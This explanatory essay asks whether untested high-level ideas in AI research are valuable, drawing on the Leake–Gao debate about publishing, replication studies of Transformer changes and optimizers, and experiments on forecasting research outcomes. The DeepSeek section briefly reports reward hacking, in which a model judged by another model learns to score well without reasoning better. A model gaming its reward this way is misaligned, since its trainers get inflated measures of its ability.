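# The Value of High-Level Ideas and of Knowing Which Are Correct in AI Research

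## The claim and the argument it answered

In AI research, a high-level idea is a proposal, without working details or experimental evidence, for how to build or improve an AI system. Examples include "give the model a long-term memory" and "train it on harder problems". In May 2024, OpenAI researcher Leo Gao argued that such ideas are generally not worth much in themselves, because researchers already have too many of them and know too little about which are correct.

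Gao was answering a call for AI safety researchers to stop publishing their ideas about AI. If an idea by itself is worth little even to people trying to build more powerful systems, then posting it on the internet probably does little harm.

### An idea and its recipe

In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek described how it taught a language model to reason. The idea can be stated in one sentence: give the model problems with checkable answers, reward it when its final answer is right, and let it work out how to get there.

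The recipe is longer. DeepSeek began with a model of 671 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. For each problem the model wrote 16 answers. A simple program marked them, either by comparing the final result with the known solution or by running the model's code against tests, with some credit for laying the answer out properly. Each answer then got a score relative to the rest of its group:

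A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

where r is the answer's own reward. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right, and (leaving layout aside) a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so a right answer scores roughly +1.7 and a wrong one −0.6. Training then makes answers of the first sort more likely and answers of the second sort less so. If all 16 are right, or all 16 wrong, no answer stands out and the problem teaches the model nothing, which means that somebody has to pick problems of suitable difficulty.

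DeepSeek used 32 problems per step, with 16 answers to each, for 10,400 steps, or more than five million answers in total. After step 8,200 it doubled the permitted length of an answer, and performance jumped. Over the whole run, the model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Nobody could work out from the one-sentence version that they should sample 16 answers per problem or double the permitted length partway through.

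DeepSeek had tried and dropped two other ideas. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which represents the course of research projects as graphs, describes both. One was to reward the model for each correct step of its reasoning instead of only for the final answer. The team found it hard to define a step and to tell whether an intermediate step was correct. Using a second model as the judge led to reward hacking, where the first model learns to score well without reasoning any better. The other idea was to search through many possible continuations of the text, much as a chess program searches through moves. The search needs another model to guide it, and the team found that model too hard to train.

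All three ideas sound sensible. Rewarding each step arguably sounds best, since a teacher who marks the working usually helps a pupil more than one who marks only the answer. That approach failed for one team early in one project, which doesn't prove that it can't work. Someone who knew all three ideas in 2024 but had no results would not have known which to pursue.

### Testing an idea

Researchers test whether an idea works by training a model that uses it and comparing that model with one that doesn't. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* with models of 1.2 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Each training run processed 23 billion tokens (pieces of words) and used eight AI chips for about 16 hours.

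Researchers usually compare the results by loss or by benchmark scores. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better, and researchers often express an improvement as the computing it saves in reaching a given loss. *Muon* (2025), for instance, reports that a new rule for updating a model's parameters reaches any given loss with 48–52% of the computing that the standard rule needs. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions. Zhao and colleagues averaged the scores from twelve benchmarks, which ranged from school science to common sense.

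One of the changes Zhao and colleagues tested shows that describing an idea in detail is different from having evidence that it works. Language models give each earlier word a weight when they predict the next one. A method called Softpick takes the n weights, subtracts 1/n from each, and sets anything negative to zero. That fully specifies the method, but nobody can tell from the formula whether it will make the model better. It took six training runs to find that Softpick helped in that setting. The three runs with it had an average benchmark score of 49.2%, and the three without it averaged 48.3%.

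### Leake's call for silence

Tamsin Leake is co-founder and head of research at Orthogonal, a group that works on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of systems that pursue goals. On 2 May 2024, Leake published *Please stop publishing ideas/insights/research about AI* on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post. It divides AI research into capabilities research, which is meant to make AI systems more capable, and alignment research, which is meant to make them pursue what people intend.

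Leake argues that far more people work on capabilities than on alignment, that they have far more money, and that building a superintelligence of any kind is easier than building an aligned one. The outcome depends on which group builds superintelligence first, so an author should ask whether an idea helps alignment more than it helps capabilities. Leake thinks the answer is almost always no. Any alignment design is "just a few changes away from unaligned", so the knowledge needed for the safe version will mostly be useful for the unsafe one too. If a safety researcher publishes an insight into how models work internally, OpenAI can read it too and will use it to go faster.

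Leake then suggests, more contentiously, that if people drawn to alignment tend to be better reasoners, they have probably already worked out more of what they need, so ideas from outside will help capabilities researchers more.

Leake concludes that ideas, insights and results about AI should stay in private conversation among trusted alignment researchers, but concedes that no infrastructure for this exists and advises people to keep such things to themselves for now. Leake also rejects the excuse that an idea is already public, because drawing attention to it can still do harm, and the excuse that its effect will be tiny, because only the direction of the effect matters. As exceptions, Leake wants more posts that teach people to reason well, and in the comments approved of publishing research on what goal an AI should have, as opposed to how to give it one. Elsewhere Leake is more tentative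 about the general view, and only leans toward thinking that the spread of AI insights does more harm than good.

The post calls a dangerous idea "exfohazardous", a variant of a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2009) defined an information hazard, or infohazard, as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone to cause it. Some writers say "exfohazard" when the harm falls on people other than the one who learns the information. *Types of information hazards* summarises Bostrom's typology, which separates data hazards, such as the blueprint of a bomb, from idea hazards, where a general idea creates a risk even without a detailed specification. Leake's worry fits the second category, but Bostrom's definition covers only true information. A proposal for a better training method that doesn't improve training is not an infohazard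 in this sense, and nobody yet knows whether a new proposal is one.

### Gao's reply, and Chan's

Gao was sympathetic to caution and did not defend alignment researchers who work directly on capabilities ("who should, like, not"). The dispute was about people who might accidentally advance capabilities by talking. Gao thought Leake badly underestimated how hard that is. Ideas that help capabilities a lot are difficult to come up with, and most published papers make no real progress. Even someone who has a good idea and tries hard to spread it will struggle without a visible record of being right, because everyone else is busy promoting their own agenda.

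Gao claimed that there are so many high-level ideas that people learn to ignore any without strong experimental evidence or the backing of someone highly respected in the field. Gao argued that the value lies in "the knowledge of which ideas are actually correct". Gao also thought that silence does harm, because alignment researchers gain a lot from understanding how the best capabilities researchers think, and because people who are afraid to say things may become afraid to think them.

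Gao's other writing is consistent with this. In *leogao's shortform*, a collection of short posts, Gao says that the hard part of research is "finding something unobvious but true". Gao also says it is reasonable to run 20 experiments for each one that ends up in the paper, with the other 19 serving to convince the researcher.

Lawrence Chan, an alignment researcher who had worked at the evaluation group METR and at Redwood Research, gave Gao's comment "a big +1", singling out the points that useful ideas are hard to find and that high-level ones are worth little. Chan mentioned having softened on the subject over the past year. An earlier post by Marius Hobbhahn and Chan, *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, had taken a middle position on work that tries to explain what happens inside a model. It recommended showing the work first to a few trusted people if it could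 do much for capabilities, and otherwise publishing it widely.

Chan added examples from the history of deep learning. In Chan's account, some insights were right, but arguably for the wrong reasons. These include batch and layer normalisation (which rescale the signals inside a network), the widely used training rule Adam, and arguably a forerunner of the reinforcement learning method PPO. Other insights were brilliant but basically useless, such as much of the work on Bayesian neural networks, which estimate their own uncertainty. Still others did harm in the long run, such as the many clever ways of building assumptions about a problem into a network's design. If that history is right, the quality of the argument for an idea is only weak evidence of whether the idea works.

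Newcomers miss this, Chan says, because nobody teaches them about the failures, and because researchers often invented the "insight" behind a success after the fact. Outsiders also overrate the novelty of their ideas because so much of the frontier is secret that they can't see where it is. One newcomer, who wrote *The Security Mindset, S-Risk and Publishing Prosaic Alignment Research*, later added a note endorsing the post less strongly and explaining that someone so new to the field could not judge how dangerous a piece of research would be to share.

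Chan made one large exception. Anyone who finds a better way to initialise a network, or a trick for using chips more efficiently, and has tested it in small or medium-sized experiments should think again before publishing. But people seldom do this by accident, since going out of their way to test a capabilities idea ought to be an obvious sign that they are doing capabilities research.

If high-level ideas are worth little to capabilities researchers, they may be worth little to alignment researchers too, and little would be lost by not publishing them. Chan partly answers this objection in a longer comment on the same post. A capabilities researcher can make a change and see whether the loss goes down. Many alignment problems, such as whether a model might be deceiving its trainers, have hardly any benchmarks, so it is easier to go astray and more important to hear from other people. On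 that view, an alignment researcher who publishes gets criticism that no experiment could supply. This is a reasonable answer, but it makes feedback the reason to publish, and a small private group can provide some feedback too.

### Four premises

Gao's claim is a couple of sentences in a forum comment and leaves a good deal unsaid. Spelled out, it seems to need four premises:

1. Most ideas fail. The hit rate, meaning the share of proposed ideas that give a real improvement in a fair test, is low.
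2. Ideas are hard to judge untested, even for experts.
3. Testing is expensive, in computing or in skilled people's time.
4. People ignore untested ideas.

Gao states only the last of these premises outright and gives the number of ideas as the reason, but a thousand untested ideas are a burden only if most of them are bad, nobody can tell which, and testing them all would take too many resources. If most ideas worked, a researcher could pick any one. If experts could tell good ideas from bad by reading them, they could sort them quickly, and if tests took almost no resources, they could test every idea. The first three premises together therefore explain why a sensible person would behave as the fourth describes.

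For the question of harm, though, the fourth matters most, because a post that nobody acts on speeds nothing up, however good its idea. But "people ignore untested ideas" is a generalisation about many authors, readers and ideas, so it may not hold for someone deciding whether to post a particular idea to particular readers.

The value of a short, vague post depends partly on who wrote it. Gao's wording exempts ideas that respected researchers endorse. Suppose that in 2024 a member of DeepSeek's team had posted, "Reward only the final answer; rewarding steps and searching over tokens didn't work for us." The post would have had no more technical detail than the bare list of three ideas. But its writer had seen the experiments, so the post would have passed on the knowledge that Gao calls valuable.

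Some readers can also test an idea more easily than others. A laboratory that already has the right model, data and test problems set up can try a suggestion with a fraction of the effort anyone else would need. Some ideas are easy for everybody to try, like the chip tricks Chan would rather not see published.

*Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* warns that a small number of publishing decisions will carry most of the impact, so five minor posts that did no harm are poor evidence about a major one. Similarly, all four premises could be true of ideas in general, and sharing a particular idea could still do significant harm if it happens to be good and reaches a reader who is ready to try it. The person who had the idea can't easily rule this out, because if ideas are hard to judge before they are tested, they can't be sure how good their own is.

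## How often proposed ideas work

Papers that introduce a new method usually compare it with a few others, on a setup their authors chose, and they usually get published only if the new method performed best. These papers are therefore poor evidence of how often ideas work. Better evidence comes from researchers who reimplement many published ideas in one code base and check which still help.

### Nineteen changes to the Transformer

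Researchers have proposed many changes to the Transformer, the neural network design behind most language models. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) tried more than 40 of them on a model of about 220 million parameters. Zhao and colleagues, who repeated the exercise with newer ideas and larger models, report that roughly five of those changes gave a meaningful improvement.

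Zhao and colleagues refer to 20 modifications, but their list includes the unmodified model, so they tested 19. They trained every version on the same text in the same order for 44,000 steps, and adjusted nothing to suit any particular idea.

They also needed to know how big a difference chance could make. Training starts from random parameter values, so two runs of identical code produce slightly different models. Three runs of the unmodified model, differing only in their random seed (the number that fixes the random choices), scored 48.20%, 48.15% and 48.53% on the twelve benchmarks. The standard deviation is about 0.21 points, and this is the noise floor. Zhao and colleagues then gave each idea a score of

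z = (benchmark average − 48.29) / 0.208

which is its distance from the unmodified model's average in units of noise. If anything beyond 2 in either direction counts as a real difference, six ideas helped, six did harm and seven made no detectable difference. That makes the hit rate 6 in 19, or 32%.

But if all 19 ideas were useless and each had a 5% chance of passing by accident, the chance of at least one passing would be 1 − 0.95¹⁹, or 62%. Zhao and colleagues therefore applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests and so lowered the threshold for each idea from 5% to 0.26%. Only two improvements still passed: Softpick, the method that sets small attention weights to zero, and HybridNorm, which changes where each layer rescales its signals.

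Zhao and colleagues then moved to a model of 3 billion parameters. Training with HybridNorm collapsed between steps 2,800 and 3,500 on each of three different seeds. Softpick trained normally and stayed ahead of the unmodified model. By the strictest count, then, 1 idea in 19 worked.

That count is probably too harsh. The Bonferroni correction is there to avoid crediting a useless idea, and the price is that it throws out good ideas with small effects. The eight most interesting candidates did as follows, with leads over the unmodified model in percentage points:

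| Change | What it alters | Lead at 1.2 billion | Lead at 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softpick | Sets small attention weights to zero | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| HybridNorm | Rescales signals at different points in the two halves of a layer | 0.67 | Failed to train |
| QK-Norm | Rescales the signals that determine the attention weights | 0.53 | 1.39 |
| Sandwich Norm | Rescales signals before and after each half of a layer | 0.51 | 0.99 |
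| ReLU² | Uses a simpler function in the second half of a layer | 0.49 | 0.93 |
| Selective Attention | Turns down the weights on distracting words | 0.45 | 1.07 |
| QK-Norm + GeGLU | Adds a different second-half function to QK-Norm | 0.34 | 1.69 |
| Selective Attention + QK-Norm | Combines the two | 0.23 | 1.18 |

Training runs for seven of the ideas finished at 3 billion parameters, and all seven beat the unmodified model. Two of these ideas had shown no effect distinguishable from noise at the smaller size, and one of those two performed best at the larger size. Counting all seven as successes gives a hit rate of 37%, but five other ideas with effects indistinguishable from noise at the smaller size were never tried by Zhao and colleagues at the larger one.

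Each version, including the unmodified baseline, had only one run at 3 billion parameters, which weakens the result. If the baseline run came out worse than usual by chance, all seven ideas look better than they are. Chance is unlikely to fully explain even the smallest lead, which is more than four times the noise floor at 1.2 billion parameters, but nobody measured the noise at 3 billion.

The evidence for Softpick is also somewhat weaker than "survived the correction" suggests. Three runs give only a rough estimate of how noisy training is. A test that allows for this, using the three Softpick runs and three baseline runs, gives a 0.53% probability that luck alone would produce a difference this large. That would be good evidence if Softpick were the only idea tested, but it doesn't meet the 0.26% threshold. The same experiments can therefore support a hit rate anywhere from zero to more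 than a third, depending on the standard of proof. The strict counts are about what a cautious laboratory could rely on, while the lenient counts are probably closer to the number of ideas that help at least a little.

### How a weak idea comes to look strong

Research on optimizers, the rules for updating a model's parameters, helps explain why so many published gains shrink or vanish. Several papers, including *Muon*, had claimed that a new optimizer reaches the same loss about twice as fast as AdamW, the standard one. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2026) compared ten alternatives with AdamW on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters.

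They found that many of the comparisons had used a weak baseline. An optimizer's most important setting is the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters. Several papers had taken AdamW's learning rate from the published recipe for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. When Wen and colleagues changed only that number for a model of about 100 million parameters, AdamW became up to twice as fast. An inventor who carefully tunes a new optimizer but copies AdamW's settings from a paper can therefore, in good faith, measure a twofold gain from an optimizer that is no better than AdamW.

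Comparing two optimizers can be unfair even when both have the same settings. Weight decay, for example, controls how strongly training shrinks the parameters towards zero. Lion works best with a weight decay of about 0.6 and AdamW with about 0.1, so any shared value handicaps at least one of them. Wen and colleagues tuned each optimizer separately, changing one setting at a time until no change helped. With this tuning, none of the ten was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW.

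Even that advantage shrank as models grew. The best optimizers were 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW at around 100 million parameters but only about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion, which saves 9% of the training text instead of the promised half. Wen and colleagues extrapolated the largest models' settings from smaller ones instead of tuning them directly, so imperfect settings could explain a little of the decline. Most researchers can afford to test only on small models, where new optimizers show their largest gains.

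Stopping a test early can mislead researchers too. Training recipes normally lower the learning rate during a run, and Wen and colleagues found that the loss curves of two optimizers can cross several times while the rate falls. A researcher who compares them halfway through to save time may pick the one that would have finished with the higher loss.

A model can also perform much worse on benchmarks even when its loss is only slightly higher. One of the changes that Zhao and colleagues tested, Sigmoid Attention, removes the requirement that attention weights add up to one. The modified model's final loss was only 2.4% above the unmodified model's, but its benchmark average was 16 points lower. On a test that asks for the last word of a story passage, accuracy fell from 42% to almost zero, apparently because the model could no longer concentrate on the one earlier word it needed.

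Ranganath (2026), in *Navigating LLM Valley*, adds that a gain may come from a better-engineered implementation rather than a better method. All of this can happen through honest, ordinary research. A researcher who tries several ideas, tunes the favourite, tests it on a small model and writes up the winner may well report a large gain that nobody else can reproduce.

The better optimizers do help, though less than their inventors claimed. Muon and its relatives, which treat a layer's parameters as a matrix instead of a list of separate numbers, consistently beat a well-tuned AdamW on the smaller models. The Chinese company Moonshot AI used a variant of Muon to train its large model Kimi K2. The hit rate among optimizers is respectable if a saving of 9% counts as a success, but close to zero if only the advertised twofold gain counts.

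Whether an idea works also depends on the training setup, so two laboratories can reach opposite results without either making a mistake. Muon did best when Wen and colleagues trained on relatively little text for the size of the model, but Soap and Kron overtook it when the team used eight times as much. Semenov and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison and ranked two other optimizers, AdEMAMix and Mars, ahead of Muon. Wen and colleagues think this is mostly because Semenov's team updated the model after much smaller batches of text. Xu (2026), in *Survey of Optimizers*, accepts that the matrix methods are a real advance but concludes that nothing replaces AdamW in every setting.

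### Seven hundred small changes

Published ideas are a select group, since someone thought each was worth a paper. Automated search gives a more complete record of what was tried. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, released autoresearch, a program in which an AI agent tries to improve the training code of a small language model. The agent edits the code, trains the model for five minutes and measures the loss on text that the model hasn't seen. If the loss has gone down, the agent keeps the change; otherwise it undoes it and tries something else.

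Kahn (2026), in *The Karpathy Loop*, reported that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements, a hit rate of just under 3%. Karpathy's own account is in nanochat's *Leaderboard*, which tracks how quickly people can train a model to match GPT-2. It doesn't give the number of experiments. The agent had worked on a 12-layer model, and when Karpathy applied its changes to a 24-layer one, the training time fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80. The hit rate was much higher in an earlier session, at 18% (15 changes kept out of 83), according to a chart in Garry's List's *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab*.

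Some of the kept changes were probably luck. Suppose that every change is useless, that scores vary only by chance, and that the agent keeps each new best. The second run then has a 1 in 2 chance of beating the first, the third has a 1 in 3 chance of beating both, and so on. Over 700 experiments the expected number of false improvements is

1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/701 ≈ 6.1

and over 83 experiments it is about 4. The real number should be lower, because many changes do harm and so seldom produce a lucky best. Still, a few of the 15 or 20 successes could easily be noise. In a Hacker News discussion started by simonpure, a commenter noticed that one kept "improvement" consisted of changing the random seed from 42 to 137. Some gains from one session also failed to appear in the next, as adlrocha, in *Auto-research*, recounts, and Karpathy's comment was "These things are fragile."

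The evidence is stronger for the 20 changes from the two-day search, at least when taken together. Karpathy trained the 24-layer model five times with all of them in place, and it averaged 0.2690 on a collection of benchmarks. The previous code had averaged 0.2571 with more training text. These runs don't show whether all 20 changes helped or only, say, 14 of them.

One run would not have been enough to show even that. Karpathy had run the previous code seven times without changing anything, and the scores ranged from 0.2512 to 0.2677. Only four of the seven runs beat GPT-2's score of 0.2565.

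The kept changes were also much smaller than what people usually mean by an idea. According to *Paper-to-Agent + Autonomous Experimentation* (2026), they included fixes to poorly chosen AdamW settings, the addition of a missing scaling factor and changes to the parameters' starting values, and most were known fixes that nobody had applied to this code. A 3% hit rate for adjustments to code that an expert had already tuned by hand is little evidence of the hit rate for proposals like "give the model a long-term memory", though small adjustments ought, if anything, to be safer.

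Karpathy's leaderboard contains a better illustration of Gao's point. Karpathy had tried many times to train the model on a different collection of text, but the well-known collections FineWeb, DCLM and Olmo each made it worse. Then a user called ddudek reported that another collection, ClimbMix, helped, and Karpathy saw immediate gains when he switched to it. The report was useful because it identified a collection that worked. Anyone could have suggested trying different training text, and Karpathy had already been doing that.

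Progress can be fast even when the hit rate is low. In a related contest, the nanoGPT speedrun, people compete to train a small model to a fixed loss as fast as possible. METR (2026) counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. Each record took only about 4% off the previous time on average, but together they cut it from 45 minutes to 1.43, a 31-fold speed-up. Later gains can be much harder to find. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two AI agents working on a version of the contest limited mainly to the optimizer. In about 10,000 runs, they reduced the number of training steps from 2,990 to 2,930, or 2%. Part of their work was removing components that had been making the result worse.

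### Ideas nobody seems to have tried

The speedrun's list of records leaves out failed attempts, so a newcomer who thinks of a change that isn't listed can't tell whether it is untried or has already failed. The research literature has the same gap because negative results are hard to publish. A student can spend three months on an idea, get nothing and move on. The next person to have the idea finds no mention of it in the literature and concludes that it is new.

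Some made-up numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose that 1 idea in 10 works, that there is an 80% chance somebody has already tried a given idea, and that people publish 90% of successes and 10% of failures. The chance of finding no paper is then 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28 if the idea works and 1 − 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.92 if it doesn't. So the chance that an idea with no paper works is

(0.1 × 0.28) / (0.1 × 0.28 + 0.9 × 0.92) ≈ 3%

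The missing paper has cut the odds that the idea works to a third of what they were. If there is only a 10% chance that somebody has tried the idea, its chance of working is about 9%, and the missing paper is almost no evidence against it. The lack of a paper should therefore count most against ideas that are simple, obvious and easy to test, which are the ones a newcomer is most likely to have. It should count little against an idea that depends on a tool or discovery from last month, or one that few people could afford to try.

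People who worry about spreading dangerous ideas are especially likely to make this mistake. Someone who believes an idea is too dangerous to pursue has little reason to spend days searching for earlier versions of it, and can't ask others about it without revealing it. They may never learn that it was published years ago with mixed results. After this happens a few times, powerful new ideas will seem easy to find.

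### What the tests may have missed

Nearly all of the 19 ideas came with a published claim of improvement, and Zhao and colleagues required each to have public code or a description detailed enough to rebuild it. Somebody had already thrown out the versions that didn't work. If between a twentieth and a third of such ideas hold up, the rate for untested suggestions, such as those in forum posts, should be lower, though no study measures it directly. Zhao and colleagues also chose the 19 to cover the main parts of the Transformer rather than at random, and a different choice could have changed the percentages a good deal.

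On the other hand, the tests put ideas that need different settings at a disadvantage, because the settings came from ordinary Transformer training and suited the unmodified model. LayerScale, for example, multiplies the output of each part of a layer by an adjustable factor that starts at 0.0001, so the layers do almost nothing at first. Its inventors adjusted other settings to suit it. With the shared settings it lost 0.9 points, perhaps only because it hadn't had time to catch up. HybridNorm might also have worked at 3 billion parameters with a lower learning rate.

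Zhao and colleagues reply that tuning each idea separately would bring back the unfairness they were trying to remove. They also point out that when Narang and colleagues tried to rescue one failed idea by tuning it, 23 of 25 attempts still fell short. That is only some reassurance, because it concerns a single idea. Wen and colleagues found that one badly chosen setting could halve AdamW's speed, and there is no obvious reason to expect a new attention method to be less sensitive. Tuning everything, as Wen and colleagues did, is fairer but takes far more runs.

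Hyper-Connections is the clearest case of an idea that may have failed because it lacked the right details. In an ordinary Transformer, each layer adds its output to a single running total, which carries information up through the network. Hyper-Connections replaces this total with several parallel streams and lets the model learn how to mix them before and after each layer. In the tests, it lost 2 points at 1.2 billion parameters, almost ten times the noise floor, and at 3 billion it stopped training at step 18,300.

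But the version of Hyper-Connections that failed was a cut-down one. Modifications in Zhao and colleagues' shared code couldn't access a layer's input, so they left out the learned mixing that produces it. They used two streams, one of which was just a slow running average of earlier outputs. They disclose all this and suggest that the method may need a larger or deeper model. Their experiment can't distinguish that explanation from the simpler one that they left out a part that matters. The result is fair for the version they built, but it is weak evidence about Hyper-Connections as its inventors described it.

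Following the original design closely isn't always necessary or sufficient for an idea to work. Zhao and colleagues simplified Selective Attention too, and it still helped. They checked their version of another method, AttnRes, line by line against its inventors' description, but it lost 6 points. Its inventors had reported gains in much larger models of a different type.

Failures are therefore harder to interpret than successes, because a failure rules out only the version of an idea that somebody built, and another version might work. The share of ideas with some working version could be well above the hit rates in these studies. But researchers can't test every version, so when they decide what to try next, the number that matters is how often a reasonable attempt succeeds.

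## How well ideas can be judged before they are tested

People in the field use "research taste" to mean the ability to tell, before testing, which ideas are likely to work. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, use the term more broadly, to also include picking interesting problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, use it for the kinds of ideas that a person or model tends to produce. They gave language models a few related papers and asked for a new idea. Between 47% and 64% of the models' ideas started from a need to connect separate lines of work, compared with 12% of the ideas in human papers. This difference in habits is weak evidence about whether either group can spot an idea that works.

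### A forecast that can be scored

In the narrow sense, taste is forecasting how well ideas will work. A judge writes down what they expect from an idea, someone runs the experiment, and anyone can then compare the forecast with the result. The forecast can be a mark out of ten, a choice between two ideas or a predicted test score. A judge's selection accuracy, r, is the correlation, across many ideas, between how good they expected each idea to be and how good it turned out to be. It is 0 for a judge whose ratings carry no information and 1 for a perfect judge.

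Neel Nanda, who works on interpreting neural networks, thinks taste is mostly learned. In *My Research Process*, Nanda (2025) compares learning it to training a network, since the researcher makes a guess, sees what happens and adjusts. Researchers find out within hours or days whether they designed an experiment well, but it can take months or years to find out whether a project was a good choice, so they learn to choose projects much more slowly. Nanda advises researchers to write down predictions before they see results, and to guess a mentor's answer before asking for it. Nanda warns that people generally become confident in their intuitions well before those intuitions are any good.

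### The same ideas before and after the experiments

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, checked reviewers' forecasts about research ideas by having the ideas carried out. In an earlier study, experts and a language model had written proposals for new ways of prompting language models, and expert reviewers had scored them. Si's team then recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each one a proposal to carry out, with 19 proposals from experts and 24 from the model. The researchers could change details such as the dataset but not the method. They spent an average of 103 hours on each project (113 for the experts' ideas and 94 for the model's). Reviewers who didn't know where the ideas came from then scored the resulting papers and code.

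| Score out of 10 | Experts' ideas, before | Experts' ideas, after | Model's ideas, before | Model's ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The model's ideas started ahead of the experts' ideas on all four measures but finished behind. Their scores fell significantly more than the experts' scores on each measure. The experts' final lead is less certain, because with only 43 projects it could be due to chance.

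Reviewers who read only a proposal tended to assume that the method would work. They seldom noticed missing comparisons or heavy computing requirements, which became obvious in the finished paper. Some proposals also included work that was never done. One of the model's ideas excited reviewers partly because the proposal called for native speakers to rate the results, but the researcher who carried it out used an AI judge instead. Researchers replaced planned human evaluations in this way for six of the model's ideas. These changes explain only a little of the drop in scores, since the conclusions stay the same without those six ideas.

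Reviewers seem to have judged the experts' ideas well on average, since the average effectiveness score hardly changed once the ideas were carried out. But for most measures, Si and colleagues found only a weak correlation between an individual idea's scores before and after it was carried out. For excitement about the model's ideas, the correlation was moderately negative, so the proposals that excited reviewers most tended to become the less exciting papers. Reviewers disagree even about finished papers, which would weaken these correlations even if the first judgements were good.

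Si's team dropped one further project because its proposal was too vague. The researcher would have had to invent the method, so the result would have shown little about the original idea. Many high-level ideas posted on forums would probably have the same problem.

Good writing can also mislead a judge. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* describes a test with 26 pairs of ideas. In each pair, one idea had been carried out and the other was a rewritten version that nobody had tried. A judge who read only the text preferred the rewrite in ten pairs, and being able to look up related papers didn't prevent this. Nobody has tested the rewrites, so some of them might really be better.

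### Picking the better of two ideas

Review scores combine whether a method works with whether the reviewer finds it interesting, whereas the question of which of two methods performs better has a right answer. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025; a different Wen from the one who compared optimizers) collected pairs of methods that a conference paper had compared on at least three benchmarks. They described each method without its results and asked which had done better on more of the benchmarks.

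Wen's team gave 45 pairs to 25 experts in language processing, five for each of five topics. The experts spent about nine minutes on each pair. Their majority vote was right for 22 of the 45 pairs, or 48.9%, about what guessing would give. Counting only the best expert on each topic raises the figure to 60%, but that figure is inflated because the team picked the best experts using the same 45 pairs, and at least one of five people who are guessing will usually do well.

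The experts agreed with one another only slightly more than they would have by chance. Each expert's answer matched the majority of their group 75% of the time, while five people tossing coins would match their own majority 69% of the time. But the sample was only 45 pairs, and a panel that is right 60% of the time could easily score 49% on that many by chance. The result therefore rules out excellent judgement but not modest skill.

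Language models without special training did about as well as the experts. GPT-4.1 got 51.9% of the full set of 1,585 test pairs right, even with a tool for finding related papers, and other models from OpenAI and Anthropic did no better. After Wen, Si and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs with known winners, it got 77% of the full set right, and 29 of the experts' 45 pairs (64.4%).

The models' scores are a little hard to compare with the experts' because the experts judged each pair once, while the models had to pick the winner twice, with the order of the two ideas swapped, to be counted correct. This rule made it harder for the trained system to beat the experts. A model that guessed at random each time would score 25%, so the untrained models' 52% may reflect some skill.

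The system's improvement came from training on outcomes. When the team instead trained GPT-4.1 on its own written arguments for the right answers, accuracy was only 48%. This fits Nanda's view that people learn taste from results and Chan's suspicion that a good argument for an idea is weak evidence. Mathematically complicated methods that didn't work often misled the experts but not the trained system.

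Published comparisons usually favour the new method, so they are an imperfect test. The team also tried the system on unpublished projects from Si's study, asking it to pick the better of each new method and its baseline. It was right in 21 of 33 cases, or 63.6%. This is closer to the problem a researcher faces, but with only 33 comparisons the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 50% to nearly 80%. A judge could also score well with no insight into particular ideas. If 20 of the 33 new methods failed to beat their baselines, for example, a judge who always chose the baseline would be right 61% of the time.

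Much smaller models can learn to do this too. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) built 11,488 pairs from public tables of benchmark results and trained models with 8 billion parameters. Under the same rule of asking twice, the best model went from 20% before training to 77.1% after, while GPT-5, without special training, scored 61.1%. The trained model was right about 71% of the time when the two methods' results were fairly close and about 85% when they were further apart.

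The skill didn't carry over well to other subjects. The best version scored 67.5% on the test pairs from Wen's study, but none of the trained versions got more than 49% right on pairs from fields such as speech synthesis and molecular property prediction. GPT-5 got 46% on those pairs. Both figures are still well above the 25% that guessing would give.

That version had also learned to give poor reasons. Mule and colleagues found that it often justified a choice by calling one idea "more recent", even though the descriptions contained no dates. Newer methods tend to win on public benchmarks, and most of the trained models favoured the newer idea when it was much newer than the other. A model can therefore pick some winners by favouring newer methods, but this doesn't help it choose between two equally new ideas.

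### Predicting how much an idea will help

A researcher choosing among many ideas also wants to know how large their effects will be. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked current models to predict this. They used eight old competitions from Kaggle, a website for machine-learning contests, with tasks such as predicting taxi fares and recognising dog breeds. For each competition, three language models proposed changes to a working solution, for a total of 288 proposals. Half were meant to improve the score, and half to worsen it while still looking like something a competent researcher might suggest. The models then coded and ran their own ideas, with a limit of 15 minutes per run.

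Five models predicted each idea's new score from the existing code and its score, the proposal, and the exact code change. Bansal's team left out 19 ideas because of failed runs or unusable predictions. They measured the effects of the other 269 in standard deviations of the results on the same task.

| Model | R² | Direction right | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 82% | 0.61 |
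| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 78% | 0.57 |
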